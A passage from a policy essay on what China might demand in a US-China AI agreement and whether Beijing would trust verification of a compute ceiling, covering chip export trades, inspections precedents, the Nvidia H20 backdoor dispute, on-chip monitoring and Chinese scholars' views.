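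The fullest official text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points call for respect for national sovereignty, fewer "technology barriers", open-source cooperation and the UN as the main channel for making rules. Leading AI countries would help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data. Under the tenth point, on safety, countries would test AI systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, but nothing in the plan limits how capable an AI may become. The plan doesn't mention the United States, export controls or Taiwan.

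China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Beijing no longer needs American help to create the organisation, but it could still ask Washington not to discourage other countries from joining, or to give the organisation a role in a wider agreement.

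The demand for a UN role looks flexible. In September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new US-China dialogue was enough to govern AI. The spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China also made its 2024 statement on nuclear weapons with the United States alone. A ceiling would be harder for the two governments to settle alone, because it would work only if other countries accepted it too. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as saying that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers.

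Sharing technology with developing countries conflicts with American policy, so it is a bigger concession than it sounds. China's planning agency and other departments issued a plan in July 2026 that includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of the Shanghai organisation, and the American chip curbs of November 2026 require licences to ship advanced chips to companies in both countries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) explains.

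### An equal say

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, set conditions for the first AI talks of Trump's presidency. Washington had to prove that American companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and both sides had to distinguish real security threats from mere competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. The talks went ahead in September even though Trump's executive order on AI had introduced only voluntary checks before release, so the first condition was evidently an opening position.

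By October the account was more relaxed. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the low-hanging fruit of China-US AI cooperation") argues that China and the United States, as two leading AI powers, should both have a say in rules and standards. It proposes starting with definitions, such as what model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. Washington could give China a say in definitions without giving up much. But under a ceiling, an equal say would let China block an increase or help decide that an American model was too dangerous to train.

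Beijing also wants Washington to stop penalising Chinese companies. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions over distillation. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep access to Chinese open-source models.

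Open-weight models could become a serious obstacle to stricter limits. MacCarthy and Schonander warn in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Beijing would see pressure to restrict these models as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Cai likewise rejects treating open-weight models as a threat on AI security grounds. Beijing would probably insist that developers stay free to publish models below a ceiling, even those just below it.

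A more practical request is for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Chinese officials sought access but didn't get it, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's programme for defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. They think access is too politically toxic in Washington to be on the agenda. An easier substitute would be for American testers to tell China about flaws they found in software that both countries use.

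The evidence that Beijing would want its political controls left alone is indirect. The Action Plan calls for respect for sovereignty and for "developmental differences", and Cai says China would not accept compliance frameworks that Washington defines alone. Exchanging tests that measure biological weapons risk need not affect censorship. But foreign auditors in Chinese data centres might see surveillance systems at work. Beijing would therefore have a reason to demand that some sites stay closed to them, and Washington would then worry about what else was running there.

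### Taiwan and the nuclear talks of 2024

China held rare official talks with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Sun Xiaobo, now the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, led the Chinese delegation. On 17 July 2024 the ministry said it had put off another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four arms packages, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had approved since the first round, and $2 billion in military financing from Congress. The ministry said talks could continue only if the United States respected China's "core interests".

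Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the nuclear talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, points to American technology restrictions and the disappointing first round. The Americans had wanted China to reveal more about its nuclear forces, while the Chinese had hoped for signs that Washington would abandon "strategic competition". Beijing lost little by suspending talks that mostly served American aims.

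Beijing also applied the linkage selectively. Four months after the suspension, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No public evidence shows that Trump's statement on Taiwan and the AI agreement were exchanged for each other.

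A large arms sale could interrupt AI talks even if Taiwan was not on the agenda. It is much less certain that Beijing would demand a concession on Taiwan before signing an AI agreement. It would have more reason to try if Washington valued the agreement highly.

### Chips for safety

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, defines "chips for safety" as a trade in which Washington would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should reject this trade, as it did in 2024.

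One argument for the trade is that Beijing evidently wants computing power. McGuire, who opposes the trade, says Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American controls the biggest constraint on their AI. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over new limits on renting advanced chips remotely, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

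Washington has also been willing to allow chip sales to China without getting any safety commitment in return. According to Fudan University, by May 2026 it had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if ten companies had bought the maximum, the 750,000 chips could have increased China's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 by between a quarter and a half. The American government asked for a share of the revenue. If it is going to allow the sales anyway, it could try asking for restraint as well. Friedman is sceptical of Plan A but includes conditional relief from export controls among the steps that could be worthwhile.

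But Beijing turned most of those chips away. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, says Beijing told customs agents not to admit them and companies to hold their orders. He concludes that Beijing will not trade away technological self-sufficiency. The refusal is good evidence against offering H200s, but not against every kind of relief. Chipmaking machines and advanced memory would help China become self-sufficient, so Beijing might value them more. Washington would also find them much harder to give, because a Chinese factory could keep using American machines after the agreement collapsed.

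McGuire objects that Washington would be helping China catch up and then hoping it kept promises that he thinks nobody could verify. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes. MacCarthy and Schonander object to the bargaining itself. They want each country to adopt safety measures for its own reasons and share what it learns, as with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, where neither side's restraint depended on the other's. That works for measures a country wants anyway but helps little with a ceiling, since a country that unilaterally stopped developing AI would expect its rival to pass it.

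Delivering the chips first could also make a later ceiling harder to negotiate. Many Americans think their lead makes China willing to negotiate, and the earlier payoff illustration shows why a state that expects to catch up can hold out for better terms.

Washington could release chips in stages, only after a ceiling was in force and only to monitored data centres. It could also rent China computing power that it could later cut off, though a Chinese government that wants independence would value this less. China could run more copies of its models, but using the chips to build a stronger one would break the agreement. Trading chips for a verified ceiling is easier to defend than trading them for a promise to test models more carefully, which would leave China free to race with the chips.

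### What the scenarios leave out

In *AI 2027*, Washington gives Beijing nothing in return for limits while humans are negotiating, and gains are divided in detail only when two AIs bargain over space. Anthropic's *2028* expects an American lead to provide leverage but doesn't say what Beijing would receive. Plan A is much more generous. Friedman notes that it gives China American methods, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the technological frontier.

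Nearly everything Plan A offers China is related to AI. The offer partly meets the demands for technology and equal standing, but Kokotajlo and his critics say little about company blacklists, the UN, developing countries or China's political controls. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI from an international project. In that case, they would value American algorithms less than Plan A assumes.

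Some omissions would be easy to repair. Washington could support a UN resolution endorsing the deal, or fund training in Africa. Taiwan would be harder to address. Friedman complains that Plan A treats it as a peripheral complication, yet the plan needs inspectors in the factories that make AI chips, and many of the most important ones are in Taiwan. Beijing would object if Taipei signed as a government, and Taipei would object if Beijing signed for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities without recognising Taiwan as a state, but this is only a partial precedent because those inspectors don't come from Beijing.

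### The price of a hotline and the price of a ceiling

A hotline requires Beijing to give up almost nothing and has benefits for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the 2024 AI talks much like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Yuyuan Tantian that an incident channel and efforts to prevent misuse both serve China's interests. Beijing agreed to the channel in September 2026 while the main chip controls were still in force.

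Beijing would probably ask for respectful treatment and reciprocity in return for the channel. It might still suspend the channel during a quarrel, as it did the nuclear talks. Rules about using the channel would require somewhat more. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. Under those rules, American and Chinese companies would both have to disclose embarrassing failures to a rival.

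In return for a binding ceiling, China would make most of its possible demands. It would want technology or computing power in exchange for giving up its chance to overtake, a veto over changes to the ceiling, and protection for its open-weight models and closed sites. It might also ask for tariff cuts, since the September dialogue took place within trade talks that covered tariff cuts and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

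Beijing would also have to consider whether an American president could keep the promises made in a deal. MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress want to write tougher chip controls into law, and Congress funds military aid to Taiwan. A later president could revoke export licences within weeks, but a Chinese company that had stopped training its best model for two years could not get that time back. Beijing would therefore have reason to demand some American concessions early, when Washington would least want to make them.

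## Would Beijing trust verification?

Early American concessions would ease one of Beijing's worries, but Chinese leaders would still have to judge, year after year, whether Washington was keeping to the limits. Scenarios usually treat this as a technical problem. In Plan A, equipment in monitored data centres shows each government what the other's chips are doing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, talks fail partly because neither government thinks technical checks would expose cheating, and succeed once AIs persuade both governments that they would.

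Beijing's trust in verification would depend on more than good equipment. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether they could catch the United States cheating, whether to let foreigners into Chinese sites, and whether to trust the monitoring devices. They might well answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. China has opened its chemical plants to international inspectors hundreds of times, but in 2025 its regulators suspected that an American company could switch off its chips from abroad.

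### Could China catch the United States cheating?

The United States has far more chips than China, so it could more easily hide a secret project. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of American chips. Those chips would have about a ninth as much computing power as all the chips in China.

Inspectors would also have many sites to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips, may need monitoring, because companies are learning to spread one training run over several sites. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further and would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect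 universities and medium-sized companies.

American law might obstruct verification. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If similar exceptions applied to an AI agreement, a president could turn Chinese inspectors away from a data centre they suspected of violating it.

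China would have some advantages, though. American data centres need planning permission and power contracts, local newspapers write about them, and unhappy employees talk to journalists. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to check a wide range of promises about AI. Both would probably work better in California than in Guizhou, where an employee who spoke frankly to foreigners might go to prison. MIRI's draft also leaves room for each country's own intelligence-gathering, so Beijing wouldn't have to rely entirely on a joint agency.

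Even perfect monitoring couldn't stop the United States from leaving an agreement. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which China had helped to negotiate, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, complains that "a certain country" abandoned its treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles. To feel secure, Beijing would need some way to deter withdrawal, such as Plan A's power to disable the other side's new data centres.

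### Would China let inspectors in?

China has more experience of foreign inspectors than its reputation suggests. By the end of 2024, the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention had carried out 701 inspections there, more than in any other country, according to China's State Council Information Office. That is about 25 a year since the Convention took effect in 1997, and 508 of the 701 were at civilian factories. These are the Chinese government's figures, but the organisation's own records would show if they were wrong.

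Most of these visits are routine inspections of plants that China has declared. Inspectors compare a plant's records with its equipment and may take samples. The Convention also lets a member demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere in another member's territory. During the negotiations, China fought for safeguards against abuse of this power because it feared that rivals would use it to spy on military sites. No member used the power in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how China would respond to such a demand.

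Nuclear inspectors see much less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but China volunteered some civilian facilities in the 1980s. The International Atomic Energy Agency chooses which to inspect from a list that China draws up. In 2002, China became the first of the five to bring an additional protocol into force, under which it tells the agency more about its nuclear dealings with other countries. Its weapons plants remain off limits, as American ones do.

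China has sometimes become less open. For years, under a voluntary arrangement among nine countries, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency how much civilian plutonium it had. It stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016, just as it was starting work on reactors that could produce more plutonium.

The United States has accused China of breaking its promises on both nuclear testing and chemical weapons. In April 2020, the State Department raised concerns that China might be conducting very small nuclear tests, and said China had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. China denied testing. The test-ban organisation said it had received data continuously from all five certified Chinese stations since August 2019, after an interruption that began in 2018. Since 2021, the State Department has said it cannot certify that China is complying with the Chemical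 Weapons Convention, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that might serve as weapons.

McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor, but doesn't say which ones it broke. In the best-known case, American officials concluded that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan after promising in 1991 to follow international guidelines against such sales. No inspectors checked whether China kept that promise. Most American complaints in the chemical and nuclear fields are also about places or activities that inspectors don't see, which is a reason to want more inspection.

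American accusations have also been wrong. In 1993, American intelligence officers believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Saudi officials opened the containers with American advisers present and found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise. A Chinese negotiator might conclude that inspectors from a third country can be fair, but that being cleared brings little reward.

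American officials already inspect some Chinese companies, which is a closer precedent for AI. Under a 2004 understanding, they visit companies to find out what happened to sensitive American goods, and officials from China's commerce ministry go with them. The ministry had been delaying many of these visits when, in October 2022, Washington threatened to blacklist companies that it couldn't check by a deadline. By the end of that year, the Americans had completed enough visits to clear more than two dozen Chinese organisations. Beijing allowed the visits once its companies' access to American technology depended on them. An offer of chips might therefore persuade Beijing to accept inspections as well as restraint.

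### What the 2025 white paper says about verification

In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. In it, the government supports strict verification of some weapons and avoids it for others.

| Subject | Beijing's position on verification | Who would face most of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Accepts inspections | China, which has declared the most industrial sites |
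| Biological weapons | Wants a binding protocol with effective verification | Countries with large biotechnology industries |
| Production of material for nuclear weapons | Supports an internationally verifiable ban, if all the key countries join | Nuclear-armed states |
| Existing nuclear arsenals | Wants verifiable cuts by the countries with the most weapons; each state should otherwise decide how open to be | The United States and Russia |
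| Military AI | Wants human control and measures to manage risk; proposes no verification | Nobody |

Some of this support commits Beijing to little. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, and talks on the material for nuclear weapons have been stuck for decades in a conference that acts only by consensus. The chemical weapons inspections are better evidence because they actually take place.

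On nuclear weapons, the Chinese government argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and cites its promise never to use them first as the best example. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detailed transparency "was never likely". If Beijing took the same approach to AI, it would pledge to keep AI under human control long before it disclosed a list of its chips.

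The white paper's section on AI deals only with military uses. In it, the government says that China will never engage in an AI arms race, and that people must keep control of weapons and take ultimate responsibility for them. The section suggests no way for other countries to check either promise.

### Why a weaker state guards its secrets

A country with a small nuclear arsenal is safer if an attacker can't find every missile, so Beijing's reluctance to reveal its nuclear forces makes sense. This reasoning only partly applies to AI, because data centres can't be moved after an inspection the way missile launchers can, and satellites can already find the largest ones. Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger without Beijing's permission.

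Inspectors inside the building would learn things that satellites can't show, possibly including which halls held the best chips and which cooling system would be easiest to disable. They would also learn how well Chinese chips work, which could hurt Beijing whatever they found. If the chips were worse than expected, Washington would know that it could wait and offer less, and if they were better, it could work out which suppliers to blacklist next.

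Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up about a third of China's compute, are a particular problem. The agreement would begin with a false declaration if Beijing left them out, but declaring them all would give American prosecutors evidence against the people who sold them and the companies that bought them. Beijing would surely want an amnesty before declaring them.

Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows the dangers of both kinds of exposure. In 1999, journalists revealed that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military communications. American investigators later found that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his chemical and biological weapons but left other countries unsure whether he still had them, partly because he didn't want Iran to know how weak he was. The United States assumed he still had them and invaded in 2003.

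Chinese strategists have another reason for caution, since leading ones in the army, McGuire reports, describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. An officer who believed this would expect American inspectors to spy as well as check for violations. But such attitudes can change. For decades, Soviet leaders called on-site inspection a cover for spying, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then, the Soviet Union was roughly America's equal in nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on them.

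### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, with performance low enough to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

Meanwhile, Americans were looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking better chips to China. In May, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. That month, China's state security ministry warned the public that foreign chips might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a device or take data from it.

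On 31 July, about two weeks after sales resumed, the CAC summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. It cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It didn't mention any test of an H20. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over documents.

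A summons can lead to a penalty under Chinese law, though it is not one itself. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed a Chinese security review in May 2023. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from it, and other Chinese companies became wary too.

Nvidia denied the same day that anyone could control its chips remotely. On 5 August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a kill switch would help hackers. The post cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

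Chinese media continued to press Nvidia. A commentary editor at the People's Daily posted a piece on WeChat entitled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", in a much chattier style than the paper uses for the leadership's views. News organisations around the world reported that the newspaper had printed it, but China Media Project pointed out that it had not. Then the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which described how Nvidia could build an H20 that turned itself off after 500 hours of use and concluded that customers could choose not to buy it.

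Officials had already begun to discourage companies from using H20s. Over several weeks, they sent notices advising against the chips, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the CAC told Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

In mid-August, news broke that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which cites Reuters. They did this only with shipments under investigation, and the trackers were not part of the chips' design. Still, Chinese officials now had a real example of covert American tracking.

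Fear of backdoors was probably only one of Beijing's motives. Schneider and Zhang suggest in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* that different ministries had different reasons. Security agencies distrust foreign technology in general. Industrial ministries wanted companies to buy from Huawei, and may have hoped Nvidia would cut its prices. Diplomats didn't want to treat the H20's return as an American favour they would have to reciprocate.

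If the accusations were mostly a bargaining tactic, Beijing could drop them for a good enough deal. One sign of flexibility came in January 2026, when China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. But China's security agencies would have a say in any agreement on AI, and Nvidia can't easily prove to them that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden.

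### Monitoring built into American chips

Yuyuan Tantian's article is directly relevant to AI agreements because it attacks "on-chip governance", the use of features inside chips to control how people use them. It cites a CNAS report and lists four such features. A chip could require a licence that its maker regularly renews, and it could estimate its location from how quickly it exchanges signals with servers in known places. It could also record what its owner uses it for, and refuse to run unapproved programs or join a large cluster.

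Yuyuan Tantian presents these features as an American plan for backdoors, but designers of AI treaties want some of them too. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes the same method of locating chips, and a secure second processor that could copy an AI chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with. Whether such a feature is a safeguard or a backdoor depends largely on who controls it and whether the other country's chips have it too.

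The Chip Security Act may make it harder for Beijing to trust verification. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would require tracking for chips that companies export to or transfer within foreign countries, but not for identical chips in the United States. If Congress first uses location checks to keep chips away from China, Chinese officials will find it hard to accept those checks later as a neutral part of a treaty.

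The bill's supporters have also strengthened part of the Chinese regulator's case by suggesting that Nvidia can build a tracker. Foster says that Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, and its staff put nothing in writing. Even if Nvidia can build a tracker, that doesn't mean it had put one in the H20.

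Kokotajlo's idea of chips that need regular codes from the rival country closely resembles the remote shutdown that the CAC feared. Beijing would have the same power over American chips, so the arrangement would at least be fair. Chinese engineers would still need to know that their switch worked on American chips and that the American switch could do nothing to Chinese chips except shut them down.

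Washington would also have doubts. A chip proves its location with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could make a chip in Guizhou appear to be in Singapore. American devices would not monitor Huawei's chips unless Huawei agreed to add them.

Human inspectors could replace many of these devices. They could start immediately, counting chips, installing cameras and making sure that nothing left the building. MIRI's draft begins with inspectors with continuing physical access to chips, and relies more on built-in monitoring as that technology improves. But Beijing would have to admit more inspectors if it trusted the devices less, and they could see what it most wants to hide.

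### Checks that need less trust

Jointly built equipment would address the fear of backdoors. Engineers from both countries could agree on a design, make more devices than they needed, and let each side take apart a random selection. If one side had tampered with three devices in a batch of ten and the other dismantled five, the inspecting side would have an 11 in 12 chance of finding at least one of the three. This works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering, which is extremely hard in a modern chip, so simple devices are better. In 2019, the researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser showed that a device for checking nuclear warheads could run on a processor from the 1970s, designed long before anyone would have thought of hiding something in it to defeat such checks.

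In 1998, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. Their cooperation collapsed the following year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. American fears of spying could end a joint project on AI monitoring as easily as Chinese fears could.

Other methods would show that a country was complying without revealing what its AI companies were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify* considers limiting the flow of data between groups of chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection outside the group. The chips could still run a chatbot, since text takes up very little data, but they could not easily join thousands of others to train a large model, because training requires chips to exchange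 enormous updates.

In a hypothetical example, a connection limited to one megabyte a second could send out roughly 200,000 words of text every second. But if a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes, one full exchange is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send. Training a large model normally requires many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors would need to check the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code. Engineers might get around the limit in part by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. The limit also wouldn't stop a country from using its existing models to do AI research.

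A more thorough method would require companies to log what their chips did. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the jobs to check the logs. To protect commercial and military secrets, they would do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order". In late 2024, the paper estimated that one version of the secure second processor could be ready within two years and then added to existing chips, if developers made the effort. Most of the other methods need years of research, so Beijing and Washington would have to start work well before they were ready to sign an agreement.

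Beijing's reasons for secrecy would matter less if most inspections took place in the United States, as they do in the story where China threatens war to get American AI development slowed. China receives the most chemical inspections largely because it has declared the most sites. If an AI agreement similarly set the number of inspections by the amount of compute, American data centres would get about seven for every one in China, without any threat of war. Beijing could hardly call that unfair, since it already argues that the countries with the most nuclear weapons should make the first cuts.

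Washington would object that it needs more inspections in China, where journalists and employees are less likely to expose a secret project. The two governments could address this by tying the number of routine visits to compute and allowing each other an equal number of short-notice inspections. American negotiators would probably insist on the short-notice inspections, the kind that China worked hardest to restrict in the chemical weapons talks.

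## What do Chinese scholars say about AI arms control?

Most Chinese scholars who write about AI and the United States want the two governments to talk, and several want rules on AI in nuclear command or a way to report accidents. Few discuss short-notice inspections, because hardly any propose a limit that inspectors would need to check. The scholars disagree about American motives, how dangerous advanced AI is, and what arms control did to the Soviet Union.

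AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing group Concordia AI, collected four expert reactions to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Two came from scholars at Tsinghua University, one came from Cai Cuihong at Fudan University, and the fourth was an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the state security ministry. All four favoured cooperation on AI risks, but in Concordia's summaries none proposed a pause or a cap on what AI can do. Concordia works on AI safety, so it had little reason to leave out such a proposal.

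### Small steps

In May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended cooperating on narrow subjects where Chinese and American interests overlap. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published that September, proposes that the two governments draw up voluntary lists of cyberattacks that neither should carry out with AI, set up a technical working group on testing, and name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao worries that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

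Her reasons for starting small are mostly political. She writes that experts already discuss many of these subjects in unofficial talks, but that new sanctions and mutual suspicion keep the governments from acting on them. None of her proposals would stop either country from building the strongest AI it can.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao begins with the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and Washington and Beijing to work out what it means in practice. In the CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic, partly because AI might be useful there. He proposes breaking nuclear operations into steps, looking for the risks in each, and agreeing on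 red lines.

Sun also warns that verification problems and a lack of trust make openness about nuclear forces unlikely soon, so he advises against rushing into technical cooperation between the two militaries. His warning doesn't cover foreign auditors in data centres, but given his caution about nuclear command, he would probably consider Plan A's inspections a long way off.

CICIR's essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to bring other countries into an effective system for governing AI. This is in tension with Beijing's official preference for the United Nations, and it suggests that some analysts close to the security services would accept a deal that the two powers made first and other countries joined later.

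### Suspicion of American safety talk

Cai supports common guardrails because she thinks both sides may become less secure if each seeks security through a technological lead. But she warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, cloud services and the movement of researchers. Xiao makes a milder version of this complaint, asking Washington not to view every part of AI governance as a matter of containing China.

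Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi discussed a summit on military AI in The Hague in a 2023 CISS report, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends in the global security governance of AI"). They argue that the United States and Europe treat "soft rules", meaning non-binding norms, as a tool for building their own advantage.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), who work at two Shanghai universities, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability") that Washington is bringing AI into its conventional and nuclear forces to preserve its military dominance. They fear this will make a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and set off an arms race in AI weapons. They want China to substantially improve its own AI-enabled forces, promote international rules for military AI, and look for common ground with Washington.

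These recommendations are compatible, since a government can negotiate about a weapon while building it, as both superpowers did throughout the Cold War. But a government that followed this advice would be slow to accept a freeze while it believed the United States was ahead. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance, which gives both armies a reason to resist limits.

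### Warnings about extinction

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone further than the Tsinghua security scholars. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI might eventually replace humanity and wipe it out. MIRI quotes this warning in its collection of encouraging Chinese statements, along with his worry that people have given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

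Zeng later helped lead a report for the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on governing cyberspace. The report proposed managing the risks of the most advanced AI through the United Nations, according to AI Safety in China. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The conference is an official event, so Chinese regulators were at least comfortable with the idea being presented there, although that didn't commit them to it.

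Fu Ying and Xue Lan also take extreme risks seriously. Fu, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xue, the dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, is known for "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust rules quickly as a technology changes. Someone with this view might prefer that the two governments review a ceiling every few months rather than fix numbers in a treaty.

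In September 2024, Fu, Xue and Zeng joined Western scientists in signing a statement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice. They warned that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They asked governments to prepare for emergencies together and fund research on verification, and said developers should have to show that a model above certain thresholds is safe before deploying it. Of the joint texts that prominent Chinese policy experts have signed, this is among the closest to a real limit, but it would still let a company train a more powerful model if the company could make the case for its safety.

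Experts with these concerns have had some success at home. The Carnegie Endowment credits an internationally connected group of "policy entrepreneurs" with creating the association that serves as China's AI safety institute. The group designed it to suit China's domestic politics, in which safety still came second to economic growth. This shows that officials will listen to such experts about a new organisation, but that is much easier to approve than a limit on Alibaba's models.

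### Arms control as a struggle

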